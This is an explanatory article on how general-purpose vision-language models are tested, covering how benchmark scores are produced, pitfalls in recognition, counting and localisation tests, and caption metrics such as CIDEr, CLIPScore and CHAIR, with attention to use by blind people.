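# Testing and comparing general-purpose vision-language models, and how reliable they are as aids for blind people

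## What vision-language models are and how a test score is produced

A vision-language model is a program that takes images and text as input and produces text. A user can send it a photograph of an envelope and ask who the letter is from, or a photograph of a kitchen and ask for a description. General-purpose models, the kind behind chat assistants, accept almost any picture and any question. Blind and low-vision people use them to learn what a camera is pointing at, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on these models, covers assistive technology first among their applications. In late 2026 the leading models include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) compares these three main releases on GDPx, a test of professional work.

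Researchers and companies judge such models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark usually yields a single percentage, which people use to rank models. To interpret that percentage, a reader needs to know how the model turns a picture into words and how the tester scores those words.

### From picture to answer

Most current models have three parts: an image encoder, a projector and a language model.

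The image encoder turns the picture into vectors, which are lists of numbers. In the common design, which Vo describes, the encoder cuts the image into small squares that do not overlap, often 16 pixels on a side, and converts each square into a vector. With squares of that size, an image 224 pixels on a side gives 14 rows of 14 squares, or 196 vectors. Further layers then adjust each vector using all the others, so that it holds information about the whole image as well as its own square. Developers seldom build an encoder from scratch. *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways to run the models more efficiently, lists CLIP, SigLIP and InternViT as the most popular encoders.

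A language model cannot use the encoder's vectors directly, so the projector maps them into the space in which the language model represents text. In symbols, the encoder g turns an image X into features Z = g(X), and the projector P turns those into H = P(Z), which the language model receives.

The language model receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and it may split it in places where a reader would not. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues note in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), where VQA stands for visual question answering, that some tokenizers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")". Developers also call the image vectors "visual tokens", although these do not come from a fixed vocabulary.

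The language model takes the text tokens and the projected image vectors as one long sequence and computes a probability for every token that could come next:

p(next token | image, prompt, answer so far)

The model picks one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the answer ends or reaches a length limit. A setting called temperature controls how it picks. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, while higher values make the choice partly random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Vo also describes designs in which the language model draws on the image vectors through separate layers instead of processing them in the same sequence as the text, but the steps are the same for a tester.

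The model always answers by generating text, even when the tester wants only a letter, and the image is only one influence on each token. The image encoder accounts for a fairly small part of the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets), while the language model has learnt from vast amounts of text which things usually appear together. It can therefore write a fluent sentence about a kettle in a kitchen that has none. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a statement that the image does not support.

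### One model for every task

Before general-purpose models, teams built a separate system for each task, such as captioning pictures or answering questions. Vo describes these early designs as "bespoke", each shaped for its task and trained on a relatively small dataset. Because each system could do only one task, it needed no instructions. The makers of a dataset divided it into a training split to learn from, a validation split to tune on and a test split to score on. A captioning system learnt from the training pictures and then captioned the test pictures, which came from the same collection and had reference captions in the same style.

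This arrangement ended when developers began to train on millions or billions of pairs of images and text from the web, and to build systems around large language models that could already follow instructions. The same model is now used for every task, and the tester specifies the task in writing. The text that goes in with the image, including any instructions on how to answer, is the prompt. It replaces the special engineering and training on the dataset that were needed before, so its wording is now part of the test.

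Testers usually run these models zero-shot, which means without worked examples in the prompt or further training for the task. Rosenthal and colleagues describe this as common practice for multiple-choice image questions. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, does the same in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* because it suits models built to take instructions in conversation. Zero-shot testing is demanding, but *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that vision-language models beat classical vision-only systems at zero-shot classification, where the model must name what an image shows. Zero-shot testing doesn't use the training split, but the test split must still be new to the model, which is hard to guarantee when training data is gathered from the web.

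The tasks fall into three families. Recognition means identifying what is in a picture and where it is, such as whether a tin holds tomatoes or beans. Captioning means describing a picture, such as a holiday photograph from a relative. Reasoning means working something out from a picture, such as which bus on a photographed timetable reaches the station before nine. The families overlap. A model that misreads a digit on the timetable will choose the wrong bus however well it reasons, and it is impossible to tell from the wrong answer alone which step failed. Vo's list of standard tasks also includes retrieval, which means finding the image that matches a description, but its result is an image, not text.

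Tests also differ in the form of the answer. In an open-ended test the model writes its own answer, and many captions of one photograph can be good. In a multiple-choice test the model picks from listed answers. Rosenthal and colleagues divide a multiple-choice prompt into the question, the options, a label such as "A" before each option, and an instruction to reply with the label. The prompt format, which is the layout that can vary without changing the meaning, also includes the punctuation after each label and the mark between options.

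### One question, from image to score

MMMU-Pro is a benchmark of university-level questions about images, covering 30 subjects from accounting to physics. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), a results page from another company that tests models, gives enough detail to follow a single question through the test.

The sample question asks what best explains the trend in an image and offers four answers: migration to parts of Central Asia, the spread of disease along the Silk Road, invasions by Mongol tribes, or famine after crop failures. The prompt tells the model to think step by step and end with a line containing "Answer:" and a letter. The evaluation software replaces a marker in the question with the image and sends everything to the model. The encoder and projector process the image, and the language model writes out its reasoning and, if it follows the instructions, the final line.

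Next, the software finds the answer in the text. Vals AI uses a regular expression, a pattern that matches "Answer:" followed by a letter, and had to loosen it because some models add formatting symbols to their answers. The software compares the letter with the answer key and records right or wrong. Only the letter counts, so a model that reaches the correct one through faulty reasoning gets full credit. Each model has one attempt at each of about 1,700 questions, and the score is the share it gets right. One question changes the score by about 0.06 percentage points. Vals AI gives the standard deviation of a score, a measure of how much it might vary by chance, as roughly 1%.

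OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on its highest reasoning setting, scored 87.51% by this procedure. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports a score of 81.2% on MMMU-Pro for the same model and setting, or 82.1% with tools. The 81.2% and 87.51% scores differ by more than six points, although the model and the benchmark name are the same.

### What can differ between two scores

Part of that gap may come from differences in the questions. EvalScope's *MMMU-Pro*, a documentation page for evaluation software, lists three versions of the benchmark: one with four options per question, one with ten, and one that embeds the question in the image. Vals AI used four options. OpenAI's announcement gives the reasoning setting and tool use but not the number of options.

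If OpenAI used ten options, the lower odds of guessing correctly would account for roughly half the gap. A model that can answer a share s of the questions and guesses at random among k options on the rest will score s + (1 − s)/k on average. With ten options, a score of 81.2% implies that the model could answer about 79% of the questions, and with four options it would have scored about 84%. The rest of the gap might come from the extra wrong options, which can mislead a model that has only partly worked out the answer, or from other settings. The published figures do not separate these causes.

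Even two careful testers set up MMMU-Pro differently, as the rules of Vals AI and Artificial Analysis show.

| Setting | Vals AI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Options per question | 4 | 10 |
| Number of questions | about 1,700 | 1,730 |
| Temperature | 0 for all models | 0, or 0.6 for reasoning models unless the developer recommends another value |
| Longest answer allowed | 8,192 tokens, or 16,384 for reasoning models | 16,384 tokens, or the developer's own maximum for reasoning models |
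| Attempts per question | 1 | 1 |

A model can change while keeping the same name. Vals AI tested two versions of GPT-4o and got 64.01% for the one from August 2024 and 62.16% for the one from November. The difference is small enough that it may be partly due to chance. A score reported for "GPT-4o" without a date could be for either version.

Testers also use different prompts. Vals AI puts its instruction after the question and asks for step-by-step thinking. Artificial Analysis, in its standard prompt for text-only multiple-choice tests, puts the instruction first and doesn't ask for step-by-step thinking. *Promptception* (2025) tested how sensitive ten models are to wording alone, and one of its prompts lowered a small model's score by 21 percentage points. Rosenthal and colleagues found that changing the prompt format could move one model from second-lowest to first.

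A larger image produces more squares for the encoder and so takes more computation. Doubling both sides quadruples the number of squares. Services therefore often shrink images before the model processes them, which can make small print disappear. At the "high" detail setting, OpenAI now accepts up to 2.56 million pixels or 2,048 pixels on the longest side, whichever limit is stricter. A newer "original" setting raises these limits to 10.24 million and 6,000. A 12-megapixel phone photograph exceeds the total pixel limit in both settings. Resolution can have a large effect on a score. OpenAI first reported 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer from screenshots, and later 74.0% with a new setting that preserved the original resolution. Testers who run open models choose how to process images themselves. *ASTERISM* (2026), a benchmark for questions about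 several images, cuts images into tiles by a rule from a standard software package for one family of models, uses the developers' own multi-image setting for another, and keeps the default settings for the rest.

Many recent models can also write out long working before they answer, and the user or tester can set how much. Grok 4 Fast scored 72.78% at Vals AI with this reasoning switched on and 63.41% with it off. Published tables now often list one model several times or put the setting in its name. The top entries in Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* in late 2026 are GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) and Gemini 4 Carbon (Medium), both at 89%, with the effort settings in brackets. A model set to high effort can reach the length limit in the middle of its working, in which case it never writes the line that the software searches for.

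When a model replies in an unexpected form, its score depends on the marking rule. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked whether an industrial part is defective, yes or no, and replies that the object is a nail. One published benchmark's software picks the option spelled most like the reply, in this case "Yes", and marks the answer correct. Software that gives no credit for unclear replies marks it wrong. When Hasan and Lwowski applied different rules to the same stored answers, the scores of two models moved by 21 and 22 points, while three models that always replied with just a letter scored the same under every rule. They tested small open models that run on a single consumer graphics card, so the finding applies less to the leading commercial models, which follow format instructions more reliably. In *ASTERISM*, which tested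 21 models, the benchmarks' official scoring code and a separate rule-based scorer also gave different accuracies for the same answers, and they ranked some pairs of models in opposite orders.

Even the Vals AI table contains a result that looks like a testing error. Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 22.77%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while the cheaper Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 81.91%. A failure in sending the questions or reading the answers is more likely to explain the 59-point gap than a real difference in ability.

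## Testing recognition: is it there, what is it, and where is it

A tester can check in four ways whether a model recognises a tin of tomatoes on a kitchen shelf. Each test has its own scoring rule, and a model can pass one and fail another on the same photograph.

| Question | What it measures | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there a tin in the picture?" | Telling presence from absence | Accuracy, share of "yes" answers, balanced accuracy |
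| "Which of these is it?", with a list | Telling the right name from the others on offer | Accuracy |
| "What is it?" | Producing the right name without help | Match with the correct name, or semantic similarity |
| "Where is it?" | Linking a name to a place in the picture | Overlap between the model's box and the correct one |

Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness Assessment of Recent Large Vision-Language Models*, put all four kinds of question to the same three open models, MiniGPT-v2, LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra. The versions they tested had about 7 billion parameters in the language model and no further training for the tasks. These models are now old, but the study shows how each test works and where it can mislead.

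The six main tasks were specialised. Three used natural scenes, in which the models had to find conspicuous, transparent or camouflaged objects. Two used medical images of skin lesions or polyps (growths on the lining of the colon). The sixth used photographs of manufactured goods, some with defects. Jiang and colleagues also tested the three models and OpenAI's GPT-4V on five general tasks, including counting.

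### Is it there?

A yes-or-no answer has four possible outcomes. "Yes" is a true positive (TP) if the target is in the picture and a false positive (FP) if it is not. "No" is a true negative (TN) if the target is absent and a false negative (FN) if it is present. Jiang and colleagues reported two figures:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN)

share of "yes" = (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + TN + FN)

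Five of the ten datasets contained only pictures with the target, and LLaVA-1.5 scored at least 0.985 on each of them. It scored 1.000 on ColonDB, a set of polyp images, but 0.268 on CP-CHILD-B, another polyp set, where only 25% of the images show a polyp.

The share of "yes" answers explains the difference. On CP-CHILD-B it was 98.3%, and together with the accuracy and the share of positive images it is enough to recover all four outcomes. If each outcome is a fraction of all the images, then

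TP = (accuracy + share of "yes" + share of positives − 1) / 2 = (0.268 + 0.983 + 0.25 − 1) / 2 ≈ 0.25

LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" for every image that shows a polyp, so its true positive rate is 100%. These images make up 0.25 of the set and "yes" answers make up 0.983, so false positives make up 0.983 − 0.25 = 0.733 of all images. The other 0.75 of the images show no polyp, so the false positive rate is 0.733 / 0.75, or about 98%, and the model correctly answered "no" for only about 2% of them.

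Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, so it gives equal weight to images with and without the target, however many there are of each. Here it is (100% + 2%) / 2, or about 51%. Tossing a coin or always answering "yes" would score 50%. Always answering "yes" would also match the perfect score on ColonDB, so the 1.000 is no evidence that LLaVA-1.5 can recognise a polyp. Always answering "no" would score 0.75 on CP-CHILD-B and miss every polyp.

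Balanced accuracy can also reverse a ranking. MVTec AD is a set of industrial photographs, 72.9% of which show a defect. LLaVA-1.5 had the highest accuracy on it, 75.0%, and Shikra had 72.8%. The same calculation shows that LLaVA-1.5 flagged every defective item but also about 92% of the sound ones, so its balanced accuracy was 54%. Shikra caught about 70% of the defects and wrongly flagged about 19% of the sound items, so its balanced accuracy was 75%.

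Jiang and colleagues concluded that the models consistently answered "yes" more often than the images warranted, but their table shows this in only 11 of the 15 combinations of model and mixed dataset. On camouflaged objects, Shikra answered "yes" 5.3% of the time, though about half the images contained one. The bias depends on the question as well as the model.

Other common scores have similar loopholes. F1 combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right, with recall, which is another name for the true positive rate:

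F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, a model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so *Personalized Object Identification and Localization via In-Context Inference with Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats an F1 of 2/3 as the baseline. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has the model list every object it can find from a fixed set of categories, rather than answer yes-or-no questions, to reduce invented objects. But it counts a reply as correct if the right name appears anywhere in it, so a model that listed every category would get full marks.

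*System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) used benchmarks in which two nearly identical questions have opposite answers, and counted how often a model got both right. A model that always answers "yes" scores zero on that measure. On three of the six benchmarks, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" more than 90% of the time, although "yes" was right for only about half the questions.

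The cause of the bias is less certain. Jiang and colleagues suggested that it comes from training, because most training examples pair an image with matching text. They also proposed two other causes of wrong answers about presence, hallucination and interference from the wording of the prompt. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 accurately described an empty sand dune when asked for a description, but reported a person standing on the sand when asked whether the picture contained a camouflaged object and what it was. Jiang and colleagues offered these explanations for selected failures and did not test them separately.

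Chan and colleagues tested a possible cause by changing the model. Attention weights set how much each token draws on the others, and much of the weight goes to the fixed text before the image. When they moved that weight to the image and the question in the last eight of LLaVA-1.5's 32 layers, the bias toward "yes" fell sharply. On one benchmark, the share of pairs with both answers right more than doubled. Removing the weight without reassigning it had little effect. On a benchmark that relies more on general knowledge of landmarks and artworks, "yes" answers became rarer but accuracy did not improve.

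The bias also appears in newer open models. *VaPR* (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5 and versions of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL tended to answer "yes" even when the correct answer was "no". Its training method reduced this bias, but the retrained models then tended to answer "no" more often than "yes". These models date from 2023 to 2025, so the results do not show how far the bias persists in the leading commercial models.

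The evidence that wording interferes with recognition is better. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) added misleading prompts to questions about bird species. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 71% to 29%, far below chance, on true-or-false questions, but only from 74% to 63% on multiple-choice questions about the same birds.

### What is it?

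Only one of Jiang and colleagues' datasets, the one of camouflaged objects, had a category name for each target. When the prompt listed all the category names, LLaVA-1.5 gave the right name for 43.6% of the images, MiniGPT-v2 for 28.5% and Shikra for 15.4%.

Without the list, a model may answer "crab spider" where the label is "spider", and exact matching breaks down. Jiang and colleagues used semantic similarity instead. A text encoder turns the answer and the correct name into vectors, u and v, and the score measures how closely the two point in the same direction, usually as the cosine of the angle between them:

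similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

By this measure, MiniGPT-v2 and Shikra did slightly better without the list (about 0.61 each) than with it (0.57 and 0.55), which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the length the list adds to the prompt. LLaVA-1.5 did slightly worse without the list, at 0.655 against 0.673. These figures are hard to interpret because they are not shares of correct answers. Less than half of LLaVA-1.5's answers with the list were correct, yet their similarity score was 0.673, so the measure must give substantial credit for wrong names.

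Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compared lists and free naming on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They started with the choice of wrong options. GPT-4o had to pick the right name for 625 photographs from four options:

- With wrong options chosen at random, it scored 99.6%.
- With options whose names resembled the right one, such as "typewriter keyboard" for a computer keyboard, it scored 95.9%.
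- With options that an image classifier often confused with the right one, it scored 90.7%.
- With all 1,000 names in the prompt, it scored 74.7%.

The 25-point range comes entirely from differences in the answer options. A model can answer an easy multiple-choice question by ruling out absurd options, but it can't do this when no options are given.

For free naming, Kisel and colleagues put a few example names in the prompt to show how specific the answer should be. They then replaced each answer with the category name closest to it in a text encoder's embedding space, so every answer could be marked right or wrong. The table shows accuracy on 31,250 photographs, using ImageNet's original labels.

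| Model | Free naming | Full list, exact match | Full list, nearest match | Answers not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.9% | 75.4% | 76.4% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7% | 63.9% | 66.7% | 10.5% |
| InternVL3.5 | 59.2% | 64.1% | 64.3% | 0.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0% | 43.4% | 52.7% | 26.8% |

The list helped two of the models and hurt the other two. LLaVA-OneVision often answered with a name that wasn't on it, which exact matching marks wrong even when the name is reasonable. Earlier studies found free naming consistently worse, which Kisel and colleagues attribute to those studies searching the answer for the exact category name. A closed-list score therefore can't be converted into a free-naming score by a fixed reduction. *Towards Fine-Grained Recognition with Large Visual Language Models* (2025) likewise warns that higher multiple-choice accuracy does not necessarily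 mean better recognition in the open world.

Smaller choices, such as how photographs were batched, also affected accuracy. To save money, Kisel and colleagues sent photographs to GPT-4o in batches of ten. Its accuracy was 75.8% when the batches were mixed and 86.0% when all ten photographs came from one category, because the model tended to give every picture in a batch the same name.

Annotators who relabelled the photographs also found that the original label was wrong for about 10% of them. With the new labels, GPT-4o's score rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while EVA-02, the best specialised classifier in the comparison, stayed at 90%, so the gap shrank from about 14 points to 8. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may have narrowed the gap further.

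Naming things precisely is harder. Yu and colleagues built questions from collections of birds, dogs, cars, aircraft and other things with many similar kinds. InternVL3, an open model, scored 99.8% at telling birds from insects and 90.8% at telling an albatross from a gull. Its accuracy at telling two species of albatross apart was 61.2% on multiple-choice questions and 62.5% on true-or-false questions, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also lost accuracy as the categories became finer. Blind people's photographs often require naming a particular product on a shelf, which involves the same step from a general name to a specific one.

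Models have improved unevenly at recognising the details that distinguish similar kinds. Between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, accuracy rose from 47% to 61% on the colours of a bird's parts and from 72% to 86% on the length of its bill, but fell from 49% to 47% on shapes.

Jiang and colleagues blamed many errors on a limited grasp of specialised concepts. MiniGPT-v2 described an image of a colon as the inside of an orange, and Shikra treated the number 500 printed on a capsule as a defect. Yu and colleagues investigated where such failures arise. They trained a simple classifier on the vectors from a model's image encoder, bypassing the language model. On aircraft types in satellite images, the classifier scored 96.0% with Qwen3-VL's encoder, while the full model scored 71.3% on multiple-choice questions. The encoder had captured the differences, but the model failed to attach the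 right names to them.

On ordinary photographs of aircraft the pattern reversed, with the classifier scoring 62.1% and the full model, here Qwen2.5-VL, scoring 94.8%. Yu and colleagues took this as a sign that the encoder was the weak part. However, the classifier had to choose among 100 kinds of aircraft and the model only among the listed options, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the satellite result.

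### Where is it?

To test location, the tester asks for a bounding box, a rectangle around the object given by the coordinates of its corners. The score compares this box with the correct one by their overlap, known as intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one box covers

Intersection over union, which measures how well the model's box overlaps the correct one, runs from 0, when the boxes do not touch, to 1, when they coincide. Vo gives 0.5 as the common threshold for a correct answer, which is fairly lenient. If the model's box is the right size but shifted sideways by a fraction d of its width, the score is (1 − d) / (1 + d). A box can be a third of its width out of place and still reach 0.5, but it must be within about 5% to reach 0.9.

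Jiang and colleagues used the 0.5 threshold and reported F1, with precision as the share of predicted boxes that were correct and recall as the share of objects found. They left out pictures without a target. Shikra did best on objects that stand out, with an F1 of 0.656 on one dataset. On VisA, which shows industrial defects, no model scored above 0.089. LLaVA-1.5 had correctly answered "yes" for every image in ColonDB, but it could not reliably locate the polyps. Its F1 there was 0.241, and about three in four of its boxes were wrong.

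They then passed the boxes to Segment Anything, a program that traces the outline of whatever a box contains. Its outlines were good on most of the datasets with the correct boxes but much worse with the models' boxes, so the models' boxes were the main weakness. Jiang and colleagues rated a model's results as high if they reached 80% of what the correct boxes achieved. The only result rated high was Shikra's on transparent objects.

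They suggested that the models struggled when a prompt combined several steps. In their examples, the models could often find an object by name or work out which object was transparent, but failed when told to detect the transparent objects. The models also found polyps better when the prompt described "flat bumps or tiny mushroom-like stalks" instead of using the medical word.

Current models locate ordinary objects far better. In *BOP-Refer*, Hodan, Bhat and colleagues (2026) tested 17 of them on 1,400 images of household and industrial objects, each with a description such as "the biggest mug". They scored average precision, which summarises precision across different levels of recall, and averaged it over ten overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 72.6%. This measure is much stricter than Jiang and colleagues' F1, so the scores are not directly comparable.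 The boxes also had to cover hidden parts of an object, so a box around only the visible half of a mug lost credit.

Older location tests can no longer separate the best models. Hodan and colleagues note that the strongest models score about 90% on RefCOCO, a long-standing benchmark, and that the RefCOCO family of datasets has labelling errors in up to 24% of cases. To avoid such errors, they calculated the correct boxes from 3D models of the objects.

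Judging distance is still a serious weakness. When the same 17 models had to give a three-dimensional box showing the object's distance and size, the best score was 12.4%, even with lower overlap thresholds. The boxes were usually centred on the right object in the image, but were often too near or too far by more than the object's own size.

### How many are there?

Counting requires a model to recognise each object and keep track of which ones it has already counted. It was one of Jiang and colleagues' five general tasks, which also covered absent objects, what objects can be used for, colours, and spatial relations. The results were informal, with three example pictures per task and no answer key for the larger set they came from. The open models each counted correctly in one picture of three, and GPT-4V in none. GPT-4V did better when asked for the colour of an aeroplane in pictures that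 had no aeroplane. It answered every time that there was no aeroplane, while the other three models always named a colour.

In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured counting more carefully, testing nine models on photographs and pictures of black dots. The table shows how often six of them gave the exact number when asked to reply with only a number. The last column gives the largest number of dots up to which a model stayed at least 80% accurate.

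| Model | Photographs of 2–10 objects | Photographs of 8–80 objects | Counting range, in dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 51% | 150 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 89% | 52% | 150 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 24% | 20 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 12% | 7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 59% | 14% | 6 |

The counting ranges are rough, and the one for Gemini 3.1 Pro could plausibly lie anywhere from 50 to 200. The models ran at low reasoning effort, and the prompt affected some models' scores. Asking Grok 4.5 to think step by step raised its score on the smaller groups from 59% to 77%. The best models can now count a few objects fairly dependably, but not several dozen.

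General-purpose models sometimes count more accurately than specialised ones. In *Count Anything at Any Granularity* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro's counting error was about half that of GeCo, a model built for counting.

Models can be worse at counting when the object is familiar. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered well-known things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo. The best models of the time averaged only 17% accuracy at counting. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, which suggests that the models were partly relying on what such pictures usually contain.

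Mirrors and glass are harder still. *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 models on photographs in which one object may appear several times. Each photograph came with a group of about seven related questions, such as how many cats are visible and how many there really are. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, getting every question right in 13.4% of the groups, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 3.4%. Five people averaged 96% on the same questions. The models did better when given the related questions together instead of one at a time.

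## Testing captions: accuracy, coverage and invented detail

Recognition tests have an answer key with a number, a name or a box for every picture, but captioning has no such key because many different descriptions of one picture are right. *CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) gives the example of a photograph of a long-haired cow. One person wrote that a cow was standing in a field, and another that a horned creature was getting its picture taken. Both descriptions are true, but the original sentences share only the word "is".

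A caption can contain a hallucination, leave out something that matters, or do both. Correctness is the share of a caption's statements that are true, and papers often call it "precision", "faithfulness" or "factuality". Coverage, often called "recall", is the share of the picture's content that the caption mentions. The caption "a room" is correct for any photograph of a room, but its coverage is so low that it is almost useless.

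### Overlap with human captions

The oldest automatic method compares the model's caption with references, which are captions that people wrote for the same picture. CIDEr, the measure that Vedantam and colleagues designed, first reduces words to their stems, so that "fishes" and "fishing" both become "fish". It then lists every run of one to four consecutive words in each sentence. Such a run is called an n-gram. Each n-gram k in a sentence s gets a weight:

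weight of k = (count of k in s / count of all n-grams in s) × log(number of pictures / number of pictures with k in a reference)

The logarithm lowers the weight of phrases that turn up everywhere, such as "in a", and raises the weight of rare ones. For each length n, the weights form a vector g_n. CIDEr takes the cosine between the vector for the candidate caption c and the vector for each of the m references s_j, and averages the results:

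CIDEr_n(c) = (1/m) × Σ_j [g_n(c) · g_n(s_j)] / (|g_n(c)| |g_n(s_j)|)

CIDEr(c) = (CIDEr_1 + CIDEr_2 + CIDEr_3 + CIDEr_4) / 4

Suppose a photograph shows a tin of Heinz soup, and its only reference is "a tin of Heinz soup on a kitchen counter". One model writes "a tin of Campbell's soup on a kitchen counter", and another writes "Heinz soup". Suppose also that the test has 1,000 pictures and the logarithm is to base 10. Words such as "a" and "on" appear in the references for every picture, so they weigh 0. Phrases about the kitchen counter each appear for 100 pictures and weigh 1. "Tin", "soup" and "a tin of" each appear for 10 pictures and weigh 2. Phrases that contain a brand name, or that include "soup" and the word after it, each appear for one picture and weigh 3.

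| Phrase length | "a tin of Campbell's soup on a kitchen counter" | "Heinz soup" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| 2 words | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 3 words | 0.36 | 0 |
| 4 words | 0.22 | 0 |
| CIDEr | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The short caption scores much higher on single words because the rare brand name carries the most weight. It scores lower overall because two words are too few to contain longer phrases that could match, while the wrong caption repeats most of the reference word for word. The short caption would still be more useful to a blind person who wants to know which tin they are holding.

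A real caption with an invented detail can also score higher than one without it. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) includes a photograph of a woman talking on a mobile phone. One model's caption added that she was sitting on a bench, which was not there, and got a CIDEr score of 0.87. Another model's caption, which did not mention a bench, got 0.54.

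Most published scores use a variant called CIDEr-D, which *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) adopted for the evaluation server of COCO, a widely used captioning dataset. Vedantam and colleagues designed it to resist gaming, since a model could raise its plain CIDEr score by repeating likely words over a long sentence. CIDEr-D drops the stemming, limits the credit for repeated phrases and multiplies each comparison by a length penalty:

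penalty = e^(−d²/72), where d is the difference in length between caption and reference, in words

In the soup example, the penalty roughly halves the score of the short caption, which is seven words shorter than the reference, and does not change the wrong caption's score. The penalty is even harsher on long descriptions. COCO captions average about 10 words, so a 30-word caption, however good, keeps only 0.4% of its score against a typical reference.

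CIDEr also needs many reference captions. Vedantam and colleagues found that it kept improving up to about 50 per picture, but the datasets of the time had five at most. With 24 references, it picked the caption that people had judged closer to the consensus in 82% of pairs, compared with 90% for people working from the same references. Those people were judging resemblance to the references, not quality, and Vedantam and colleagues warn that the most typical description is often not the one people like best. Overlap scores also can't be compared between languages. Manea and Libovický (2025) note in *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* that the scale of these scores differs from one language to another.

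### Similarity between image and text

CLIPScore does without references. It relies on CLIP, an image encoder with a matching text encoder, trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the web so that a picture and its own caption get vectors pointing in similar directions. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, feed the picture to one encoder and the caption to the other, and compare the resulting vectors v and c:

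CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

In practice the cosines ranged from about 0 to 0.4, so CLIPScore multiplies them by 2.5 to spread them over a scale from 0 to 1. When reference captions exist, RefCLIPScore is the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), of the CLIPScore a and the cosine b between the caption's vector and the closest reference's vector.

CLIPScore worked well on short captions. Its rank correlation with one set of expert ratings was 0.51, compared with 0.44 for CIDEr and 0.53 for RefCLIPScore. Hessel and colleagues also paired true captions with altered copies from FOIL, a dataset in which Shekhar and colleagues (2017) had replaced one noun phrase with a plausible wrong one, such as "motorcycle" with "bicycle". CLIPScore gave the true caption the higher score in 87% of pairs. CIDEr did so in 83% of pairs with one reference caption and 91% with four.

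CLIPScore does poorly when the picture alone can't show whether a caption is true. On captions for news photographs, it matched people's choices 65% of the time, against 93% for the best overlap measure. It did better on alt text, the written descriptions that screen readers speak aloud. There its scores had a correlation of 0.48 with sighted experts' quality ratings, compared with 0.25 for caption length alone.

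Reading a label is harder still, because the version of CLIP that Hessel and colleagues used takes pictures 224 pixels on a side and cuts them into only 49 squares, so the brand name on a small label may disappear. Vo notes that CLIPScore can reward captions that mention plausible but absent objects. Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) add in *PoSh* that CLIP limits text length and may cut off long captions. They also warn that a measure built from the same components as the captioning model may fail on the same pictures as the model, which could be dangerous for people who depend on the descriptions.

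### Counting invented objects

CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced, looks for hallucinated objects directly. The software maps the words of a caption to 80 kinds of object in COCO with a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as "person". It then checks each object against two records of what the picture shows, the labels that annotators gave to objects in the image and the objects that the reference captions mention. It reports two figures, and lower is better for both:

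CHAIRi = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

Between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions from the 2018 models contained an invented object. The most common was a dining table, often after the word "sitting", which suggests that the models were relying on which words usually appear together. Rohrbach and colleagues also compared ordinary versions of five models with versions trained to maximise CIDEr. In three of the five, the CIDEr-trained version invented objects in a larger share of its captions. In the worst case the share rose from 8.4% to 13.6%, while the CIDEr score improved by 9%.

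CHAIR has no entries for brands, colours or numbers, so it could not catch a caption that named the wrong soup. It also doesn't penalise omissions, so a model can get a perfect score by mentioning very little. *VALOR-EVAL* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used 20 COCO pictures to test how well CHAIR detects invented objects in freer text. On captions by GPT-4V, which used many words missing from CHAIR's synonym list, CHAIR scored 6%. A version that used a language model to match the words scored 82%.

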